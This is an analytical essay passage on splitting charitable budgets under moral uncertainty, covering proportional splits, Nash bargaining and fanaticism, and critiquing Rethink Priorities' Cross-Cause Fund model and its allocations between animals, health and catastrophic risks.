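The donor could instead split the money in proportion to credence, giving animals 60%. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe this as intuitively attractive in many cases and note that some philanthropists already do something like it. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* uses a similar case, in which a woman divides her donations between global health and the future. The approach treats each moral view as owning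 a share of the donor's resources, which an imaginary representative of that view can trade or lend. A representative who thinks the next five years are critical for AI could borrow from one who is willing to wait.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a related idea, in which representatives of the views receive resources in proportion to the donor's credence and then bargain over what to do. One way to predict their agreement is Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash. Let a be the share for animals, and assume that every dollar does as much good as the last and that everyone gets zero if the talks fail. The agreement is the value of a that maximises

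(1 + 9a)^0.6 × (1,000,000 − 999,999a)^0.4

The first bracket is the good done according to the view that favours animals, and the second is the good done according to the view that favours the future. Animals get about 0.56 of the budget. This is slightly less than 60% because, even on the view that favours them, money for the future does a tenth as much good as money for animals, so their representative loses a bit less by conceding money.

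| Method | Share for animals | Share for the future |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest view | 100% | 0% |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | 0% | 100% |
| The same, after rescaling each view's scores to run from 0 to 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Split in proportion to credence | 60% | 40% |
| Nash bargaining | 56% | 44% |

The third row shows how much the result depends on treating the two views' units as the same. Once the donor rescales the scores, the million no longer has extra influence, and the more likely view wins. There is no agreed way to tell whether a "unit of good" in one moral theory equals a unit in another, so a donor can't get the right scale from the theories alone.

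Bargaining avoids this problem, because multiplying all of one view's scores by a thousand doesn't change the agreement. However, it requires a fallback for when talks fail, and philosophers disagree about what that should be. If the fallback is that each representative spends their own share, instead of getting nothing, the result here is 60% for animals, since neither can gain without the other losing. Starting with shares in proportion to credence is also odd, because the donor wanted to find out how to divide the money. Plant notes that Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had worked out the approach in technical detail, tentatively considered it worse than the leading alternative.

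### Fanaticism

The view that favours the future has 40% credence in this example, but a donor who maximises expected choiceworthiness would still give everything to the future if that credence were anything above about one in 111,000. This is known as fanaticism, where a very unlikely view or outcome decides everything because so much would be at stake if it were true.

Fanaticism can also reverse the result. Suppose the donor gives 0.1% credence to an inflated version of the first view, on which a dollar for animals does 10 billion units of good. That adds 10 million to the animals' expected score. The total far exceeds the future's 400,000, so animals get everything. Someone else could then propose a more inflated version of the other view. To stop this, the donor needs a reason to give such versions much lower credence or ignore them.

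Splitting the money prevents this. If the donor's credence in the view that favours the long-term future falls to 1%, a proportional split gives that cause 1% of the budget, and Nash bargaining gives it about 1.1%.

The drawback of these methods is that they barely respond to the stakes. Suppose that on the second view a dollar for the future does 11 units of good instead of a million. A proportional split still gives animals 60%, and Nash bargaining raises their share from 56% to 62%. A donor who thinks there is a 40% chance that the future matters a million times more might reasonably expect that to change the budget by more than six percentage points. Some philosophers accept fanaticism because they think every alternative has results that are at least as bad. Splitting the budget means passing up huge expected gains if the scores do share a scale.

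### Davis's case for doubt

In 2025 Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities argued in *We Should be Uncertain about Cause Prioritization in Philanthropy* that nobody should be very confident in any of these rankings. Choosing between bednets, hen campaigns and pandemic prevention requires answers to disputed questions about animals, future people and risk. Davis accepts that some comparisons are easy. Saving 100 lives is better than saving 10, and saving lives is better than showing people art for an hour at the same cost.

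The evidence on those questions consists mostly of thought experiments. Philosophers ask, for instance, whether trillions of lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion excellent ones, then reject theories whose implications they find unacceptable. Every theory has some bad implications, and people disagree about which are worst. Medical researchers can repeat a trial, and careful readers still distrust a single small one. Davis thinks a philosophical argument is usually weaker evidence than a single small trial, and that 75% confidence in an answer to one of these questions is probably too high.

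It is also uncertain how best to combine moral theories, a question philosophers have studied in detail for only a few decades. Rethink Priorities has a tool that simulates a parliament of moral views. Given the same beliefs, the tool could send at least three quarters of the money to any one of global health, animals or preventing catastrophes, depending only on the method used to combine them. Under some methods, adding one project to the options could also redirect much of the budget.

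Davis thinks that among charities with the same aim, the more effective ones are better on almost any moral theory. He considers the Against Malaria Foundation better than United to Beat Malaria at saving lives with nets, and thinks a donor who wants to help animals would struggle to find better charities than those Animal Charity Evaluators recommends. But he objects to claiming to know which option is best across all causes.

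Davis argues persuasively that donors should be less confident in moral theories. He sees this uncertainty as a reason to split their giving, but he doesn't fully defend that step. A donor who becomes less sure of every theory and still maximises expected choiceworthiness may end up giving everything to the option with the largest stakes. To justify dividing the budget, the donor also needs a method such as the proportional split, which rests on the same kind of philosophical evidence.

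A donor might also object that values aren't much like medical facts. People who have thought for years about whether creating happy lives is good may have settled convictions, and no future experiment will prove them wrong. This is a fair reason not to give up a considered view just because others disagree. But it doesn't settle whether a hen feels as much as a person or whether extinction risk will fall, which are partly questions of fact.

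### When every view loses

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objects to giving each cause a fixed amount every year. Because opportunities change, a fixed budget implies that a hen is worth more relative to the future in some years than in others. Another plan might then do better according to every view.

For example, suppose that the last $1 million in each budget achieves the following:

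| | Hens helped by the animal budget | Units of extinction risk removed by the future budget |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 1 million | 2 |
| Next year | 3 million | 1 |

If the funder moves $1 million from animals to the future this year and $1 million from the future to animals next year, it helps two million more hens and removes one more unit of risk overall. Everyone should prefer this plan, however they weigh helping hens against reducing risk.

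Splitting can also miss good compromises. In the 60:40 example, the proportional split does 6.4 units of good per dollar on the first view and about 400,000 on the second. Suppose a third project, perhaps one that makes advanced AI both safer and kinder to animals, scores 8 on the first view and 900,000 on the second. It isn't the top project on either view, so it gets nothing if each view's representative spends their share on their favourite. Nash bargaining would give it the whole budget, which does more good on both views than the split.

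Sempere acknowledges that letting worldviews trade would probably fix the flaw, and Open Philanthropy had such trades in mind when it wrote about deals. But someone has to notice the opportunities to trade, which takes more research into how causes compare. A funder that splits its budget to avoid comparing hen welfare with extinction risk still needs people who can estimate how much each budget achieves from year to year.

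### Small donors

None of this gives most individual donors a strong reason to split their giving. Karnofsky wrote that worldview diversification doesn't make sense for someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving still thinks smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area. An extra $1,000 won't use up the best opportunities in either cause, so the argument from diminishing returns doesn't apply.

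A small donor who cares about how the whole field divides its money should usually give everything to the cause that gets too little. If a donor thinks animals should receive 60% of the total but they receive 20%, giving everything to animals would bring their share closer to the target than splitting the gift 60:40. If many donors did this, they might eventually overshoot, but they could adjust their giving as the totals changed.

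The exception is a donor who splits out of fairness to conflicting convictions. The proportional rule applies to a budget of any size, and someone who half believes two moral views may feel better acting on both. That is reasonable, though it has more to do with the donor's integrity than with doing the most good.

### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, its main funder. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its figures for two catastrophic risks:

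| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, the organisation committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Together the two programmes received $416 million in 2025, roughly two fifths of everything it directed. This spending is only a rough measure of support for longtermism, because the organisation thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, in which case making it safe would also greatly benefit people alive now.

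The animal figure is harder to find. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports more than $400 million in grants for people and farm animals together. If animals still received the 17% of near-term giving that Simnegar reported in 2023, they got about $68 million, a sixth of what went to AI and biosecurity, but their share may well have changed. Each fund now lists its own featured grants, and the organisation no longer keeps a central database of them. In a forum discussion started by Dalva, one person asked whether the organisation publishes how it splits money between worldviews, and another said that it used to publish a yearly overview of its grants but no longer does.

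Other funders show a similar imbalance. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* (2026) records about $2.5 million from its Animal Welfare Fund to 21 grantees over six months, though grantmaking was paused for the first month. EA Funds is also replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with one for transformative AI. Global health gets far more than animals do. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants in 2025, and GiveWell expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. The $1 billion commitment comes from Coefficient Giving.

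The totals could soon change again. In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving predicted that the AI boom would bring a surge of new philanthropy, and it has since said that nobody knows how much will arrive or when. People who made their money in AI may be especially inclined to spend it on AI safety. If they do, an extra dollar there will probably achieve less than it does now, and the case for giving a small donation to animals will be stronger. Coefficient Giving already says that staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve with its AI and biosecurity grants. It is also significantly increasing its giving to farm animal welfare this year.

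Hardly anyone is checking whether this balance is right. In 2025, Rethink Priorities found that 2% of the research effort at ten organisations went into comparing particular projects across causes, or about four full-time researchers out of 222. More than three of the four worked at Rethink Priorities itself. Another 9% of the effort went into ranking broad causes, and 89% into choosing projects within a cause. At Open Philanthropy, which had one of the largest budgets to divide, Rethink Priorities found the equivalent of one and a half people ranking causes and nobody comparing particular projects across them.

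## A published model that compares the causes directly

Rethink Priorities now divides real donations with a model that scores projects for animals, people and the long-term future together. The model belongs to its Cross-Cause Fund, which opened on 20 May 2026. The fund pools donations and passes them on to eight other funds:

- For animals: the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two programmes of the Navigation Fund, one for farmed animals in general and one for cage-free campaigns.
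- For human health: GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which works against lead poisoning.
- For catastrophic risks: Longview Philanthropy's funds for AI safety and nuclear weapons policy, and Sentinel Bio, which pays for biosecurity.

Rethink Priorities chose these funds partly because it could find or model data on what they achieve. It left out climate change, alternative proteins and efforts to attract more donors, and US law bars it from supporting political candidates. Adelstein ranked political donations and growing the movement highest, so the results can't show whether he is right.

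Anyone can run a version of the same model on their own assumptions with the Donor Compass, a free online tool. It has a four-question quiz and an advanced mode with all the inputs. The new model produces a recommended budget split, while the 2023 model estimated the expected value of each project.

### Scoring one fund

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that researchers first simulate what each fund achieves, thousands or even millions of times. They measure the effects in whatever units suit the fund's work, such as years of chicken suffering averted or years of human life saved, and sort the effects into six periods. The first covers the next five years, and the last covers everything more than 500 years away.

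Next come the worldviews, of which there were 14 at launch. Each one supplies moral weights, a weight for each period, and a risk profile, which is a rule for turning a wide spread of possible results into one number. For each kind of effect,

score = moral weight × the sum over all periods of (effect in the period × weight of the period)

and a fund's total score is the sum over all its effects.

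Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example using data from March 2026. The example's worldview is neutral about risk, gives animals no weight, and counts effects more than 500 years away at 10% of their value. GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the following ten, 65 in the 80 after that, and none later. With weights of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7 for those periods, this adds about 12,900 to the fund's score. Less disability and higher incomes bring the total to 20,024. The figures are probably per million dollars, which would make the total equal to the 20 DALYs per $1,000 that the earlier calculations used for bednets.

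The table shows the scores of five funds under two risk profiles. Everything else about the worldview stays the same.

| Fund | Neutral about risk | Sceptical of the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Longview, nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| Longview, AI | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

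The numbers in the first column are so large because the simulated effects of the catastrophe funds after the year 2500 are around 10^32 years of human life. Giving that period less weight hardly changes how the other funds compare. If the biosecurity fund is credited only with its effects in that period, a donor would have to reduce the period's weight from 10% to about 2 × 10^-28 before GiveWell scored as high. In practice, a risk-neutral donor's ranking of the funds depends entirely on this period unless the donor ignores it.

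The second column uses a risk profile that discounts very good results. It counts simulated outcomes in full up to the 97.5th percentile, then reduces their weight steeply, to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th. GiveWell's estimate barely falls, because its best results aren't much better than its typical ones, but the three catastrophe funds come out as harmful.

This happens because the profile reduces the best outcomes but leaves the worst ones at full weight. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of gaining 100 units, a 1% chance of losing 100, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 1. Under the sceptical profile, nearly all of the gain disappears and all of the loss remains, so the project scores about −0.95, although it is twice as likely to help as to harm. Some donors do care more about avoiding harm than doing good, but a donor who only thinks that extreme simulations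 are unreliable should distrust the extreme harms as well. Rethink Priorities concedes that the 97.5% cut-off is a judgment call and that another threshold would have produced different results.

A donor's attitude to risk also affects how much the far future matters. In answer to a reader, Laura Duffy pointed out that a very cautious donor who gives the last period a weight of only 1% might refuse to fund some work on catastrophes. If a project has a real chance of raising the risk of extinction, counting the far future makes the possible harm enormous, as well as the possible benefit.

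### From scores to a budget

The model allocates money in steps, which for the Cross-Cause Fund are $2 million each from an assumed budget of $200 million. After each step, it lowers the score of any fund that received money to allow for diminishing returns, so another fund may be the better choice for the next step.

The table below gives several of Rethink Priorities' worked examples. "Longtermist" and "sceptical" are the two worldviews from the previous table. The animal worldview is also sceptical of the best outcomes, but it gives a chicken a weight of 0.4 and a shrimp 0.1.

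| Budget | Credence in each worldview | How the views are combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Longtermist 100% | No need | Biosecurity 100% |
| $100 million | Longtermist 100% | No need | Biosecurity 60%, nuclear 40% |
| $10 million | Sceptical 80%, longtermist 20% | Split in proportion to credence | GiveWell 80%, biosecurity 20% |
| $10 million | Sceptical 80%, longtermist 20% | Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Biosecurity 100% |
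| $100 million | Longtermist 45%, animals 40%, sceptical 15% | Split in proportion to credence | Biosecurity 27%, nuclear 18%, animals 40%, GiveWell 15% |

The fourth row is another case of fanaticism. On these scores, the longtermist worldview would determine the result until the donor's credence in it fell to about 4%. At that point, the harm expected from biosecurity work under the sceptical worldview would begin to outweigh the good expected under the longtermist one.

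In the last row, animals get 40% because the donor put 40% credence in the worldview that favours them, and catastrophic risks get 45% for the same reason. When money is split in proportion to credence, the donor mostly settles the division between causes before running the model, and the calculations then identify the best funds within each worldview.

Rethink Priorities uses several methods to combine worldviews. At launch it used nine, including Nash bargaining, and assigned a credence to each. The fund follows the average of the resulting budgets, weighted by those credences. If a donor in the 80:20 example gave 75% credence to the proportional split and 25% to expected choiceworthiness, GiveWell would get 60% of the money and biosecurity 40%.

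That average limits the share of the budget that a fanatical view can take, but it also sets a minimum share. As long as the longtermist scores are astronomically high, the method that maximises expected choiceworthiness gives its whole share to catastrophic risks, even when the donor's credence in longtermism is as low as about 4% in this example. If a donor becomes much less convinced by longtermism, only part of the budget may therefore move. Rethink Priorities advises against giving any one method more than 50% credence. It also favours bargaining methods, partly to stop an extreme view from taking over the budget.

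### The recommended split

At launch the fund recommended 46% for animal welfare, according to Chris Leong, a commenter who thought this was too much. Another commenter, Nick Laing, said 13% of the money went to the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which leaves about 33% for the two Navigation Fund programmes.

In August 2026 a reader complained that animals were getting 2.5 times as much as human health, and AI risk twice as much. These ratios imply about 45% for animals, 18% for human health and 36% for what the reader called AI risk. That last share probably also covers nuclear weapons and biosecurity, since the ratios leave no room for them. If so, the division between causes had barely changed since May. Rethink Priorities posts the current percentages on the fund's homepage and revises them as it updates the model. It warns in *Cross-Cause Fund* that it is less confident in how it divides money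 among the catastrophe funds than in the rest of the allocation.

Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000 and followed the recommended split. At the August ratios, roughly $320,000 would have gone to animals, $130,000 to health and $250,000 to catastrophic risks. The whole round was less than half of one $2 million step in the model, which assumes a budget of $200 million.

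A fund with $700,000 to give has little reason to worry about using up the best opportunities, but Rethink Priorities treats each gift as part of the giving of a "megadonor" with enough money to exhaust them. It adds in its *Frequently asked questions* that the recommended amount for some funds could be several times their present budget. Treating gifts this way makes sense if the fund grows, or if other donors to the same eight funds follow a similar split. If neither happens, the fund would probably do more good by giving as a small donor would, to whichever options the others neglect.

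Rethink Priorities gives three reasons why animals get so much of the money: most individuals who can suffer are animals, some projects help huge numbers of them cheaply, and the results are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophes. It says animals don't get all of the money because future people count for a lot under some of its worldviews, because it takes seriously the possibility that animals matter far less than humans, and because animal funds can't spend as much money effectively as health funds can.

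The last reason is important for the division between animals and people. On the earlier estimates, a dollar for cage-free campaigns does about 40 times as much good as a dollar for bednets. Under any worldview that accepts those estimates, health should get nothing until the animal funds have received enough money to reduce their returns by a factor of 40. So either some of the worldviews give animals much less weight, or the researchers expect returns to fall very quickly, and probably both.

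Its reasons for not giving everything to AI risk are weaker. The first is that many AI projects are speculative, but the neutral scores above already include the probability of success, as any expected-value estimate must. The second is that health charities help people who are suffering today, which matters only to a donor who thinks present suffering is more important than future suffering. The third is that some aversion to risk, or some doubt about whether anyone can predict the far future, favours spreading the money. Only this third reason explains the result, and the table of scores shows how strong it is, since one change of risk profile makes all three catastrophe funds look harmful.

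### What moves the result

According to Rethink Priorities, beliefs about risk, cluelessness and the moral weight of animals affect the split at least as much as estimates of cost-effectiveness do. At launch, for example, five of the 14 worldviews, which Duffy described as "clueless", gave no weight to anything more than a century away. Together they had 30% of the credence, so a proportional split guarantees that 30% of the budget goes wherever near-term effects are best. If Rethink Priorities had given them 60%, a large part of the money for catastrophic risks would probably have gone to animals or health instead.

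Small changes in the moral weights of invertebrates can also shift the allocation to animals substantially, because shrimp and insects are so numerous. Within catastrophic risks, the allocation depends heavily on how the researchers divide the total risk of extinction among AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities considers that division uncertain and says that small changes to it can move significant parts of the budget.

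Leong doubted that ordinary animal projects deserved 46% of the money when AI might soon make them irrelevant. Marcus Davis replied that the model already cut the value of all work outside AI by 40%. He chose that figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and he called it an approximation without a rigorous model behind it. Raising the cut to 90% left the share for animals much the same. AI got little more, and catastrophic risks as a whole got less, probably because the cut also applied to work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

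The cut lowers the scores of animal and health funds by the same proportion, so it can't change which of them ranks higher. Under a worldview that is sceptical of the best outcomes, the AI fund scores below zero, and cutting the other funds' scores won't make it attractive. Under the neutral longtermist worldview, the biosecurity fund scores ten times as high as the AI fund, so cutting the biosecurity fund's score by 90% only brings them level. Davis gave a similar explanation, saying that a donor needs a certain attitude to risk before taking long shots at all.

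The test shows that the result is stable when everything except AI work becomes less valuable, but it doesn't cover the possibility that AI affects the causes differently. Leong expected biosecurity staff to adapt to a world with powerful AI more easily than animal advocates would, and Davis thought this was possible. He also thought that animal groups might change their methods, for example by using AI to monitor welfare much more cheaply. Leong suspected that organisations are too resistant to change for that.

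In May, Duffy said that a more detailed study of how the inputs affect the split would come out soon, but Rethink Priorities was still preparing it in November. Without it, the model has a serious gap, because its main advantage is that people can see which assumptions matter. The Donor Compass lets donors vary the inputs, but it doesn't show which of the 14 worldviews, or which method of combining them, is responsible for the 46%.

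### What changed by November

By November 2026 Rethink Priorities had rebuilt several parts of the model.

At launch, each worldview had a single weight for each period. A donor might give the year 2500 a low weight because effects fade, because nobody can tell whether the effects will be good or bad, or because people who don't exist yet have no claim on us. The model did not distinguish between these reasons. Each worldview now has a wash-out factor and a separate cluelessness factor for each of the six periods. The model also counts the lives of people born later separately from the lives of people who are saved. A donor who sees no value in creating new people can therefore exclude the later lives without claiming that the future is unpredictable.

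The change fixes a confusion that Duffy had pointed out in May, but choosing a number is still difficult. Even a wash-out factor of one in a million, which sounds extremely sceptical, reduces 10^32 years of life only to 10^26. One factor also still has to cover both the year 2527 and a year a million years from now. Duffy admitted that her team didn't have a good sense of how many powers of ten to take off the last period.

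The second change separates the probability that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does. Suppose one chicken has an even chance of feeling pain as strongly as a person and an even chance of feeling nothing, while another certainly feels pain half as strongly as a person. Both have an expected weight of 0.5, and the launch version treated them alike. But helping the first chicken is a gamble, and a donor who squares the chance of a gain, as the cautious person in Buchak's example does, would give it a weight of only 0.25. The new version can reflect this. Under cautious worldviews, it will tend to lower the scores of shrimp and insects most, because they are the animals least likely to be sentient.

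The model now also separates distrust of extreme simulations from dislike of risk, which makes it easier for a donor to avoid counting the same worry twice.

Each fund now has its own multiplier for AI, which replaces the single cut used before. A multiplier below 1 means AI will probably make the fund's work less useful, and one above 1 means it will help, perhaps by speeding up research. The model accounts separately for the chance that AI causes extinction and so ends the fund's benefits early. Davis had wanted something like these separate multipliers when he answered Leong, since he thought biosecurity and nuclear weapons might need different figures.

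The number of methods for combining worldviews has fallen from nine to six. Rethink Priorities still isn't sure which method is best, even after commissioning a report on the subject from Harry Lloyd, a philosopher who specialises in moral uncertainty.

### Who built it

Laing's main worry was about the people behind the model. He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank the research team's interests by their earlier work. It found that half of them had been strong advocates for animals and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Two had worked closely on the Moral Weight Project. Laing thought the work was of very high quality, but said that a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices needs a team with more varied opinions. He compared it to economics, where Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman both did excellent work and often reached nearly opposite conclusions.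 (He also believes that animals should get far more of effective altruists' money than they do now.)

Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, answered that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, including his own, and that this is why it publishes its assumptions. He said Laing had the wrong list of people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began in global health research, and Davis had started a global health charity before he managed an animal fund. Some people had complained to him that the organisation favoured animals too much, and others that it favoured catastrophic risks or global health too much. He asked critics to name specific inputs they thought were wrong.

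He is right that a mistaken input is better evidence of bias than a list of past jobs. He is also right that researchers can't easily bias a result when they don't know which way an input will change it. But this applies much less to a chicken's moral weight than to attitudes to risk, because everyone knows that a higher moral weight favors animal welfare. Laing's list was also roughly right. Rethink Priorities says that the people who run the fund come mostly from two teams, including the one Laing had looked up.

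Money is another possible source of bias. Rethink Priorities has received grants from, or done paid research for, the organisations behind seven of the eight funds it recommends, all except Sentinel Bio. It says it has no part in their grant decisions and analyses their work independently. Since the seven include funds for animals, health and catastrophic risks, these ties give it no obvious reason to favour one cause. But they could make it reluctant to leave out a fund, or to report that one does more harm than good.

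Laing and Davis agreed that the best remedy is for other groups to build rival models. Nobody else has yet built one on this scale, so readers can't tell how much of the 46% comes from the evidence and how much from one organisation's judgment.

### What the model leaves out

Vasco Grilo objected to the choices in the Donor Compass quiz. Its first question asks how much animals matter. The lowest answer is that only humans matter, which values animals at zero, and the next lowest values a shrimp at 0.1% of a human. Someone who weights animals by their number of neurons would value a shrimp at about one millionth of a human, a thousand times lower. Grilo said that he, Laing and William MacAskill all hold views between these two answers. Davis replied that early testers had wanted a simple quiz and that people with detailed opinions should use the advanced mode.

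The practical harm is small for most people in the gap. Bednets already do more good than cage-free campaigns when species are weighted by neurons, so a donor who uses that weighting but picks "only humans matter" will still get roughly the right budget. The quiz does more harm to donors who don't know what to think, because they have to choose one set of weights. Grilo suggested adding an answer for people who are very uncertain, and Laing liked the idea. Grilo also wanted the fund to pay for research on how to compare species, but Duffy said the model doesn't yet cover such research.

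Another commenter gave consequentialism, the view that only results matter, far less credence than the fund's default of 60%. His preferred theory, on which people have several basic duties that can conflict, wasn't among the options. Rethink Priorities accepts that other moral theories fit the model badly. The model has to give every option a single number, and people who think morality is about duties or rights don't reason that way. Its worldviews for these theories approximate what their supporters would probably recommend. The model doesn't yet include virtue ethics.

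The assumed time of perils probably affects the result more than any of this. If the risk of extinction instead stayed at 0.1% a year and the population at 10 billion, $1 million for extinction work would be worth about 100,000 DALYs at Adelstein's price. If the fund's scores are also per million dollars, that is five times GiveWell's 20,000, rather than more than 10^26 times, and well below the 800,000 for a cage-free campaign. So under a worldview that is neutral about risk and gives hens a substantial weight, this assumption can decide whether the money goes to preventing catastrophes or to hens. Modeling several possible paths for the risk, which Duffy named as an area for improvement, would be more informative than adjusting the moral weights again.

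The model also leaves out indirect effects, and the argument about soil animals is only one example of why this matters. In the March data, the lives that GiveWell saves have no effects after the first hundred years. But malaria nets must have some influence on the distant future, even if nobody knows whether it is good. If a grant to GiveWell changed humanity's chance of survival by a billionth as much as a biosecurity grant of the same size, its score on the neutral longtermist worldview, now 20,024, would rise or fall by about 10^22.

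The model gives catastrophe funds a long-run component and health funds none, which assumes an answer to the question that divided Tomasik, Grilo and Adelstein. This may not change which fund comes first under a longtermist worldview, since a fund with a billionth of the leading fund's benefit would still rank below it. But it could easily change the order of the health and animal funds behind it, and which of them look better than doing nothing. Rethink Priorities had hoped to add indirect effects before the end of 2026.
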